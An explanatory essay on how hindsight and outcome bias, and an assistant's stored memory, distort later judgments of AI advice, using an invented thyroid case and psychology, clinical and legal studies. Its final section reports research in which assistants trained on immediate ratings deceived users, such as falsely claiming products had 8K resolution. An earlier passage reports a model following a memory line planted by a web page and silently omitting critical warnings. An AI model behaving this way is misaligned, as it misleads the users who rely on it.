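# How hindsight and stored memory distort later judgments of AI advice

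## What it means to judge AI advice after the fact

People ask AI assistants for advice on subjects such as health, money and law, and often judge it weeks or months later, when they already know how things turned out. Some rely on memory, while others ask the assistant the same question again or read someone's account of a case online. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how knowing an outcome changes people's view of what came before it. AI assistants add a complication because information about the outcome can also reach the assistant, through its stored notes about the user, its training data, or the way someone later describes the case.

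The model is the trained program that generates the text, and the assistant is the model plus whatever its maker has added, such as memory or web search. The advice date is when the assistant gave the advice. Outcome knowledge is anything a person or a model knows about what happened after that date. Advice quality is how good the advice was, judged only on the information available on the advice date.

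### The thyroid example

This invented case will recur throughout. In March a woman tells an AI assistant that she has been tired for two months and asks what is wrong. The assistant lists six possible causes, with an underactive thyroid fourth, and tells her to see a doctor if the tiredness continues. In June a blood test shows that her thyroid is the cause, and she asks the assistant to explain the result. In July she asks the March question again from the same account, and the assistant names the thyroid first. In August she posts online that the AI spotted it.

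Ranking an underactive thyroid fourth was defensible in March, though it looks poor in August. *The differential diagnosis of tiredness* (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 26 studies of patients who saw a family doctor about tiredness, and pooled the soundest of them. Doctors found depression in 18.5% of these patients and serious physical disease of any kind in 4.3%. An underactive thyroid accounted for only part of that 4.3%, although it was among the most common of the physical diseases, along with diabetes and anaemia. These are averages, and a doctor would adjust them for the woman's age and history. If she had also typed that she was always cold and putting on weight, which the NHS, Britain's public health service, lists as symptoms of an underactive thyroid, fourth would have been too low. A reviewer can work all of this out from what she typed in March.

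We assumed in the example that the thyroid caused the tiredness, but real results are less clear. In the studies that had a comparison group, physical disease was as common in patients who were not tired as in those who were, so even a positive test may not explain the tiredness.

### Good advice and good results

Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and said its evaluation must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

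Baron and Hershey also sort information by who has it. Some is known only to the decision maker when deciding, some only to the judge when judging, and some to both. In the thyroid case, only the judge has the blood test, but both have the woman's message and the medical facts about tiredness. The assistant may also have had notes on her in March that she never looked at. A reviewer who hasn't seen those notes can be wrong about what the answer was based on, even after reading the whole conversation.

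Good and bad advice can each have a good or bad result, so there are four combinations. Their names in the table come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto in Amstat News. The cases in the table are variations on the invented one.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | Deserved win. The assistant lists the thyroid among other causes and sends her to a doctor, and the blood test finds it. | Bad beat. The assistant gives the same answer, but the laboratory mixes up two samples and she goes untreated until winter. |
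| Bad advice | Dumb luck. The assistant declares, from tiredness alone, that her thyroid is certainly to blame, and the blood test happens to agree. | Just deserts. The assistant tells her that it is stress and that she needs no doctor, and she goes untreated until winter. |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people reward it before anyone notices that the process was flawed. Dumb luck also makes the assistant look most brilliant. By Stadje and colleagues' figures, telling tired patients "it is certainly your thyroid" would be wrong for well over nine in ten of them. Yet a patient for whom it proves right has a better story to tell than the woman who got a sensible list.

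The quality of advice depends on what the assistant could have found out as well as what it knew. If the assistant should have asked the woman whether she felt cold, its failure to ask counts against the March answer equally in all four boxes of the table. Baron and Hershey point out that criticizing a missed chance to gather information is just as valid after a good result, but a bad result makes people notice the omission.

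### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was after learning what happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision or advice higher after a good result than after a bad one. The two often act together, but they affect judgment differently. A reviewer with hindsight bias reads the March conversation in August and thinks that a tired woman obviously needed a thyroid test. With outcome bias, a reviewer can accept that a thyroid problem was unlikely in March and still rate the answer higher because the thyroid turned out to be the problem. Baron and Hershey separated the two biases by telling people the odds, and the result still affected their ratings.

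Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, distinguish three parts of hindsight bias: misremembering one's earlier judgment as closer to the truth, feeling that the outcome was bound to happen, and believing that one saw it coming. A person can show one of these without the others. The bias can also reverse. In an earlier experiment that Groß and Bayen describe, people who had lost money on a risky share purchase in a made-up scenario rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than people did beforehand. One explanation is that people find it easier to forgive themselves for a loss they could not have foreseen.

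So hindsight can make the same advice look better or worse. Knowing the blood test result, the woman gives the assistant credit for listing the thyroid, while a stricter reader might ask why it was only fourth on the list.

### Four things to score

By the end of August, someone could score the March answer, the woman's memory of it, the July answer or the August post. Only the March answer is the advice she received, but people tend to judge the others in its place, and the June result has influenced all three.

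When the assistant wrote the March answer, nobody had the blood test result, so the outcome could not have influenced the advice. It can still influence the score if the reviewer knows it. This is the reason for blinded review, in which reviewers rate advice without knowing the outcome and, where possible, without knowing who or what gave it.

The woman's memory of the list could be distorted in a way that psychologists can reproduce in the laboratory. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of someone who guesses that humans use 30 muscles for talking, learns that the number is 72, and then has to recall the guess. Recalled guesses shift towards the right answer, even when researchers ask people to ignore it. Similarly, the woman might remember the thyroid as second on the list, or first. The analogy is loose because these experiments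 test people's memory of their own guesses, while she is recalling a list that an AI wrote. She may also have skimmed the list in March and remember the thyroid only because of what happened in June.

In July, the outcome enters through the assistant's persistent memory, which is information about a user that it stores and brings into later conversations. The woman discussed her blood test with the assistant in June, so the result is in its notes, and it should now put the thyroid first. The July answer has its own advice date, and overlooking a diagnosed thyroid condition in July would be bad advice. The grading instructions in *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, go further. On questions about a patient's latest status, they count a correct answer as incorrect unless it shows use of the patient's stored history. The July answer may well succeed by that standard,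 but it would do so by using the June result, which was not available in March.

The August post was written with the outcome already known. "The AI spotted it" leaves out that the thyroid came fourth in the assistant's answer and that a blood test found the problem. If she adds that she had been cold all spring, which she never typed in March, readers see a clearer case than the assistant did. The same can happen to any case text, the written description of a situation given to a model or a reviewer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* that language models could name a diagnosis more easily when the case text was drawn from notes written after the diagnosis. Bean, Payne and colleagues remark in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that testimonies of successful self-diagnosis with AI are now common. Such posts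 can end up in the training data of a later model.

### Asking again

In July, the woman retested the assistant by asking it the old question again after she knew the outcome, without controlling what it could see. Stored memory can spoil far more careful tests than hers. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to work out where an ambiguous photograph was taken, then realising that it could identify the town from earlier chats and having to rerun the experiment.

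A replay is a more disciplined way to ask again. The tester first restores the inputs, memory and tools to their state on the advice date. Restoring the memory requires a memory snapshot, a copy of what the assistant had stored about the user on a given date, in this case the day in March when she first asked.

A replay has to keep out leakage, which is information from after the advice date reaching a model that should be answering as of that date. Leakage can come from stored memory or from training data. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after its training cutoff, but they may well describe events from before it. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) give the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. A model with a later cutoff may simply recall the reported answer, while a model with an earlier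 one would have to reason. Zhang and Stadie add that a high score on old questions does not prove leakage. It can also come from skill, or from what they call recency, the legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff because training data cover recent periods more densely. The woman's blood test was private until August, so memory is the likely source in her case and training data hardly matter. The reverse would be true for a public event such as a bankruptcy or an election.

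Search tools also leak information about later events, sometimes in places a tester would not check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a web search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, in which the top result had a false date and revealed later events.

Even a replay with no leakage produces a new answer, and language models can word and rank things differently from one run to the next. A replay therefore estimates what the assistant tended to say in March. If the woman kept the original conversation, a reviewer should start there, because only that record shows what the assistant told her.

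### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about a case like this one tend to mix up three questions: whether this answer was good, whether this assistant gives good advice when it draws on its stored memory of this user, and whether the underlying model is competent. The August post is about a single answer, but many readers will take it as evidence about the model. Someone defending a bad answer may do the reverse and cite the model's exam results.

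Bean and colleagues show how much a model's general competence can differ from the quality of a particular answer. They gave ten medical scenarios to three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all old by now) and recruited 1,298 people in Britain to work through the same scenarios, most of them with one of those models to consult. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, and the participants' own final answers included one in fewer than 34.5%. Part of the drop came from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary facts. The models' answers also contributed. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the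 correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may do better on all these measures, but a high average would still not rule out a bad answer to a particular person.

Stored memory also makes a given user's assistant behave differently from the model alone. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) put 100 everyday questions to five models, changed only what the assistant remembered about the user, and measured how often an answer lacked something the user needed for safety or for the decision. Adding one remembered line, that the user prefers short, simple answers, raised that share from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. A language model wrote the scenarios and two others graded the answers, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The comparison between answers with and without the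 line is more reliable, because the question and the facts of the case were the same for both.

Memory can reverse which of two models leaves out critical information more often. With only the facts of the case in memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro left out something critical in 7% of answers and GLM-5.3 Flash in 9%. Cahyono then averaged over four kinds of remembered preference or trait, including one planted by a web page, and counted the answers that dropped a critical item without telling the user. DeepSeek did so in 30% of answers and GLM in 19%, largely because DeepSeek saved the planted line every time and followed it. A user who chose DeepSeek for its results without such memories would have picked the model more likely to leave out a warning later.

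## How knowing the outcome changes a reviewer's rating

Anyone who reviews the March answer in August already knows about the blood test. Psychologists have run many experiments on people who judge a decision after learning its outcome, almost always a decision made by a human rather than an AI. They have found both hindsight bias and outcome bias, including in doctors who review other doctors' work.

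### The outcome looks more predictable

A standard way of measuring hindsight bias comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. The others also read a final sentence about the outcome, which Fischhoff varied so that some read that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and some that the war had ended in a stalemate.

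Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while students who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. For the Gurkhas, the chance was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than students who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether the ending was true or false.

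Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, one group of students rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 when they had no ending, 5.78 when they had read of a British victory and 4.11 when they had read of a Gurkha one. Something similar could happen with the woman's message. To a reader who knows about her thyroid, two months of tiredness sounds like a slow hormonal illness, but it would have fitted depression just as well if she had turned out to be depressed.

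Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, they still rated the reported endings 9.2 points higher. A second group guessed how students who hadn't known the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A fair-minded reviewer has roughly the second group's task, because they have to work out how things looked to someone who didn't know the result.

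Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), repeated the task of ignoring the ending with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tried the same task with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect of 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically to that of *Hindsight Bias*, so it may be an earlier report of the same project. Hindsight bias also appears in other tasks, such as recalling one's own guesses, so these failures mainly cast doubt on how large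 it is when people read neutral stories about strangers.

### The decision gets a different mark

If a bad outcome looks predictable, the decision that led to it looks careless. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in each case to keep this effect out of the ratings. In their first case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the gap between ratings for good and bad outcomes was 0.70.

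The students rated both versions of each case, scattered through a long list, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. The two ratings were the same in 46% of pairs. When they differed, the successful version got the higher rating almost five times as often as the unsuccessful one.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online and showed each of them only one version. On the rating scale, 2 meant the decision was correct, all things considered, and 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. On average, people still approved of the decision after a failure, but only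 mildly. The replication was much larger than the original but used only one story, and another story might give a larger or smaller gap.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated the successes higher. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 of 705 respondents said the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and the rest were neutral or thought it should. Even those 44 gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The researchers asked the question after the rating, so some people may have been defending the rating they had just given. Still, it seems that many members of the public would not consider it a mistake to rate advice by its result.

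Baron and Hershey also used gambles, where there is nothing more to know, because students might have assumed that the physician in the medical cases knew more than they had been told. In one gamble, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also considered the result of the option he turned down. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won. Users could likewise rate advice they rejected higher or lower after finding out what it would have led to.

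The result of one decision also affects whether people want the same decision maker next time. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

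Yet the losing classmate had played better. A black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch to the other deck, and a red card is a reason to stay, so the loser was right to switch and the winner made the wrong choice. The students could see this evidence but mostly went by who had won money. Someone who keeps or drops an AI assistant after two memorable answers may be doing the same, although results can be fair evidence about an assistant whose workings nobody can inspect.

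### Professional reviewers

Students and online volunteers have little training in judging medical decisions. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) instead tested 112 practising anaesthetists on 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

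Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The shift was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. The reviewers were anaesthetists judging work they did every day, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain these results.

An experiment at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam also looked at the reasons reviewers give. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors, mostly family doctors, grade trainees in six invented cases. In one case, a trainee sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the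 case, but in the other the patient gets worse because it was a clot.

Supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after favourable outcomes and 5.25 after adverse ones. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average grade was a pass after a favourable outcome and a fail after an adverse one. The supervisors also wrote more criticism after adverse outcomes, an average of 2.35 points per case against 1.80. About 97% of their comments concerned the diagnostic process, and few mentioned the outcome. Someone who read only those comments would see detailed objections to the trainee's reasoning but could not tell that a luckier trainee had received fewer. When the supervisors graded each case again after writing their comments, the scores did not change.

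Baron and Hershey suggested that an outcome produces more objections to the process because it draws attention to the arguments on one side. A death on the operating table, for example, makes the risk of surgery stand out. They tested this by asking students how much various considerations mattered. The students' answers supported the idea for decisions made by physicians but not for those made by patients, so it can only be part of the explanation.

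Some doctors have shown this shift of attention while discussing a case. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran focus groups on a real psychiatric case and revealed an outcome halfway through the discussion. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone returned to passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. The doctors did not change their own preferred plan. These results are preliminary and come from ten participants, but they fit how Fischhoff's students treated the account of the war.

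### Whether ratings fall or rise

When ratings differ between good and bad outcomes, we can't tell from the difference alone which outcome moved them. In the Erasmus cases, the trainee overlooked a possible diagnosis in both versions, so perhaps 5.25 was about right and the supervisors were too generous when the patient recovered. Finding out requires an experiment with a group that learns no outcome.

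Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and family doctors to rate four cases chosen to range from excellent to poor care. Each doctor learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. Ratings of the headache case, which showed excellent care, did not differ significantly by outcome. The table gives the share of doctors who called the care adequate in the other three cases.

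| Case | Intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, most doctors who didn't know the outcome approved of the care. A good outcome raised approval only a little, while a bad one cut it by nearly half. In the chest pain case, few doctors approved to begin with, so a bad outcome could hardly lower the figure, but a good one tripled it. The individual percentages are uncertain by about ten points in either direction, but the pattern suggests that bad outcomes lower ratings most when the advice was decent, and good outcomes raise them most when it was poor. An assistant that declared "it is certainly your thyroid" would be giving poor advice, so its rating would have more to gain from a good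 outcome than to lose from a bad one.

Plaum and colleagues also asked doctors how likely a bad outcome had been. For abdominal pain, doctors who knew no outcome estimated 14.9%, and those who had read of a bad outcome estimated 32.4%. For chest pain, the estimates were 49.2% with no outcome, 62.2% after a bad outcome and 38.2% after a good one. These doctors therefore also showed hindsight bias, which may account for part of the change in their ratings. Unlike the students in the bypass case, they had not been told the odds.

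### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The headache case is encouraging because it suggests that clearly excellent care can still be rated fairly when reviewers know it ended badly. The researchers think this happened because the bad outcome was rare and doctors recognized that whatever they had read. The doctors' estimates of its likelihood stayed between 6.6% and 8.0%. An earlier American study using the same case also found no significant difference. But this single case combined excellent care with a rare complication, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

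Knowing the outcome seems to change ratings more when the decision was a close call. The Erasmus team deliberately wrote cases with two plausible diagnoses, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% death rate because it made the decision look difficult. But the evidence is mostly indirect, and one direct test found no difference. In some of Baron and Hershey's cases, the physician had two conflicting estimates of the death rate, 12% and 4%, instead of a single 8%. The outcome affected ratings about equally either way. With only 29 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and it tested only one kind of ambiguity.

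Clear standards should also help, because they leave less room for the outcome to influence the rating. Caplan and colleagues asked their anaesthetists to judge reasonable practice for themselves, without written criteria, which probably left plenty of room for that influence. The study does not show how much written criteria would have narrowed the gap.

The effect of severity is easier to see. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents along with investigation findings. The events and findings stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. On a five-point scale, ratings of staff responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. The perceived importance of investigating rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73, which suggests that serious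 harm attracts review even when people could learn the same lessons from a harmless incident. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4 throughout, so people blamed staff more without thinking the incident had been easier to prevent.

Forty-one of the participants had expertise in patient safety or in investigating incidents. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it. The experts held staff less responsible in general, but the outcome seems to have affected their recommendations about punishment about as much as the public's. Six of the 41 experts chose at least one punitive recommendation after little or no harm, and ten did after a death, a rise of about ten percentage points. Among the 100 members of the public, the number rose from 25 to 34. The comparison is rough because there were so few experts, but it fits the idea that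 experts start from a lower level of blame and then respond to the outcome like other people. Similarly, years of experience made no difference to the ratings in the Dutch emergency study.

Seeing both outcomes at once changes judgments more. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "moral luck" for cases in which two people do the same thing and only one causes harm. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, participants compared a lucky and an unlucky agent directly. About 70% completely agreed that the two deserved the same judgment of wrongness, and 71% that they deserved the same blame, but only 59% that they deserved the same punishment. *Moral luck in investment contexts* describes a similar finding by Kneer and Machery. Most people who saw both cases judged them alike, but when different people saw each case, their evaluations depended on the outcome.

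This may explain why so many people in the bypass replication thought the outcome should count, since they saw only one version. Readers of the woman's August post also see only one version, because nobody posts the matching story in which the same list of six causes didn't help.

### When people look back more leniently

People who suffer a bad outcome sometimes show less hindsight bias about it and sometimes more. Groß and Bayen describe a study of manufacturing workers in which those who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than those who had kept theirs. Other experiments have found more hindsight bias after a bad outcome. For instance, people who had just missed an attractive deal came to think that missing it had been inevitable.

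How much control a person had seems to matter. The wish to forgive oneself arises mainly when a person was partly responsible for the result. When they had no control over it, believing that it was bound to happen is comforting. Groß and Bayen caution that the evidence for these motives is mixed. If people do want to forgive themselves, a user who chose to follow an AI's bad advice might decide that nobody could have foreseen the problem, which would excuse the assistant too. A stranger reviewing the same conversation would not have this reason to be lenient.

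People do not always hold someone more responsible when the outcome is worse. In the bypass replication, they held the decision maker more responsible after a success (6.01 out of 7) than after a failure (5.51), whereas Lea and colleagues found that responsibility rose with harm. This may be because Lea's cases were all safety incidents, in which there was something to blame staff for, while the bypass was a reasonable choice for which someone could take credit. When advice turns out well, people can therefore give the adviser extra credit as well as rating the advice itself more highly.

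### When the adviser is an AI

There is little direct evidence on whether people punish an AI more than a human for the same bad result, or give it more credit for a good one. The studies that come close measure other things. An experiment could test the question directly by presenting identical advice as coming from an AI or a person, varying whether it turned out well, and asking people to rate the advice. If people treat the two differently, the gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes would be larger for one adviser than for the other.

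A lower rating for failed AI advice would not be enough to show that knowing the outcome changed the rating, because people already rate AI advice lower when they don't know its result. In *Me vs. the machine*, participants read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some believed another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic.

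People may penalize algorithms more than humans for errors and imperfections, according to earlier research summarized by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Three of the four studies they cite appeared before ChatGPT, so the finding may not carry over to an assistant that people talk to every day. An error also differs from an unlucky result. A missed forecast gives some information about the forecaster, but the death in the bypass case added nothing to the stated odds.

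*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, a brain-imaging study with about a dozen people for each adviser, points the opposite way. Participants received both good and bad advice, and by the second run they were following the human's bad advice less than the machine's. The study is too small to outweigh the earlier research, but it shows that the penalty for algorithms is not universal.

People may accept an unfavourable decision more readily from an AI than from a person. HKUST (2026), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes experiments in which participants learned that a manager or an AI system had made a decision for or against them. They thought favourable decisions were fair whoever made them, but thought unfavourable ones were fairer if they came from the AI. This difference disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often replicate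 human biases. However, the participants were judging how fairly they had been treated, which is different from judging whether advice was good.

*AI Advisor or Human Expert*, by Stachowicz and Idzikowska, comes closer to everyday advice. Its 212 participants imagined following or rejecting advice from an algorithm or a human expert about airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment. They then reported their regret, their disappointment and their willingness to use the same source again. But the study looked only at negative outcomes, so it could not test whether people give an AI extra credit after a good result. That extra credit is what matters for a post like the woman's, and research on algorithms has mostly examined their mistakes.

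## When the outcome is fair evidence about the advice

The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the odds when they judged the bypass operation, but people who judge AI advice seldom do. A user who can't tell how reliable an assistant is can learn something from how its advice turns out, and a reviewer who ignores every outcome loses that information. How much is lost depends on whether there is one case or many, and on what the outcome shows.

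### What one success is worth

Suppose good advisers succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. A reviewer thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good or poor, then learns that one piece of its advice succeeded. Among 100 good advisers and 100 poor ones, 80 good and 60 poor advisers would have succeeded. Since 80 of those 140 successes come from good advisers, the reviewer's confidence that the assistant is good should rise from 50% to 57%. A failure would be stronger evidence. Only 20 good advisers would have failed, compared with 40 poor ones, so the reviewer's confidence should instead fall from 50% to 33%.

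Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, extends this to longer records. It multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Each success here multiplies the odds by 80/60, or 4/3, and each failure multiplies them by 20/40, or 1/2. After 16 successes and 4 failures, even odds become (4/3)¹⁶ × (1/2)⁴, or about 6.2 to 1, a probability of 86%.

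| Record | Probability that the assistant is a good adviser |
|---|---|
| No results yet | 50% |
| 1 success | 57% |
| 1 failure | 33% |
| 12 successes in 20 | 11% |
| 14 successes in 20 | 47% |
| 16 successes in 20 | 86% |
| 32 successes in 40 | 97% |

A reviewer who sees 14 successes in 20 learns almost nothing about whether the adviser is good or poor, because 70% is halfway between the success rates of good and poor advisers.

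The multiplication works only if the cases are independent. Suppose 20 people ask in the same week whether to fix their mortgage rate, the assistant tells all of them to fix it, and rates rise. That is close to a single success counted 20 times, so the reviewer should stay near 57%. The record must also include the failures, and a collection of stories that people chose to post may leave them out.

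The 80% and 60% figures are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the gap between them. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, uses a similar example with a wider gap: 75% of good decisions turn out well and 75% of bad decisions turn out badly, so one bad outcome raises the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%. Outcomes are much weaker evidence when complaints usually clear up whatever anyone advises. If poor advisers succeeded 78% of the time, 16 successes in 20 would raise the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the adviser is good only from 50% to 51%.

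Even a long record is mainly evidence about the assistant in general, not about a particular answer.

### Facts that the outcome brings to light

An outcome can also be evidence about a single piece of advice if it reveals something that the adviser knew or could have found out. Baron and Hershey accept this, and they think it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision at first if all we know is that it ended in a space shuttle accident. They think outcomes are most useful when the decision maker knew much more than the judge does, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide that knowledge.

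American judges have disagreed about how to treat such evidence. In Sherrod v. Berry, a 1988 case described in *Hindsight Evidence*, a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges considered the lack of a weapon irrelevant, because they thought jurors should not know more than the officer had known. The dissenting judges thought it could help jurors decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

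The essay argues that an outcome is relevant if it makes some disputed fact more or less likely. The missing weapon is relevant because witnesses disagreed about the movement. An outcome is irrelevant to whether a known risk was worth taking. A father who bets half of his children's money on black at roulette has a 52.6% chance of losing it, and whether he wins doesn't change how prudent the bet was.

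Evidence is also less useful when there is better evidence of the same fact. A witness who says that the red car ran the stop sign adds little if there is a video of the accident. A saved conversation with an AI assistant is often like that video. A reviewer doesn't need the June blood test to work out what the woman typed in March, because the reviewer can read her messages.

The outcome is more useful when the reviewer can't see all the information the assistant had. Suppose the woman had mentioned in January that she was always cold. Her diagnosis would be a good reason to check whether the assistant had stored that remark. If it had, the reviewer could mark the March answer down for ignoring a fact it had at the time.

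Some outcomes are much stronger evidence of a bad decision than others. *Hindsight Evidence* compares a fatal heart attack after surgery with a sponge left inside a patient. The death is worse, but heart attacks also happen after careful surgery, whereas careful teams hardly ever leave a sponge behind. With AI advice, the equivalent of the sponge might be the discovery that a court case the assistant cited doesn't exist. The advice was bad even if the user wins the dispute.

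The size of a loss can also be evidence about the advice. If a client asks for a safe investment and loses 2%, that hardly suggests negligence. A loss of 40% suggests it more strongly, and a loss of 99% may suggest fraud.

A bad outcome can't help a reviewer choose between cases that all ended badly. Every negligence claim involves an injury, so the injury doesn't separate strong claims from weak ones. But carelessness is more likely in these cases than in everyday life. Drivers who hit another car while changing lanes, for example, are more often careless than drivers who change lanes without a collision. The same applies to a file of complaints about an assistant, because nearly every one describes something that went wrong.

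US federal judges may keep relevant evidence from a jury if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The essay cites two mock-jury studies of close cases in which knowing about the accident made people more likely to find fault. The share who did so rose from 24% to 57% in one and from about 33% to 67% in the other. Some of that change could be legitimate, because a little real evidence can tip a close case. In a case where most people already agreed, the outcome moved the share by only nine points.

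The essay concludes that courts should consider outcomes more often than they do. That conclusion is harder to apply to a single AI answer. A reviewer can usually find in the transcript the facts that the outcome could help establish, and knowing the outcome can still distort their judgment of everything else.

### Ratings given at once and ratings given later

Users can rate an answer as soon as they read it, before any outcome could bias them, but they may not yet have the facts they need to judge it. This matters for training as well as for reviews, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, rewards models for answers that people rate highly.

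In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate ratings reward pleasing answers. Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the advice influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes.

The argument depends on two ways of estimating how much a user will benefit from a conversation. The foresight value is the average benefit given what the user believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is the average benefit according to a separate model of the world. An assistant can raise the foresight value by exaggerating, because that can change what the user believes, but exaggerating can't raise the hindsight value as long as the separate model isn't given the conversation.

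The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the assistant gives its advice, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The rater sees the simulated consequences before giving a rating. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant cannot raise its rating by persuading the user to believe them.

Liang and colleagues tested this on small Llama models that acted as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played both the customer and the rater. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer could not. When the researchers trained it on immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily while the actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, this assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. An assistant trained with simulated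 consequences admitted that none of the products had it.

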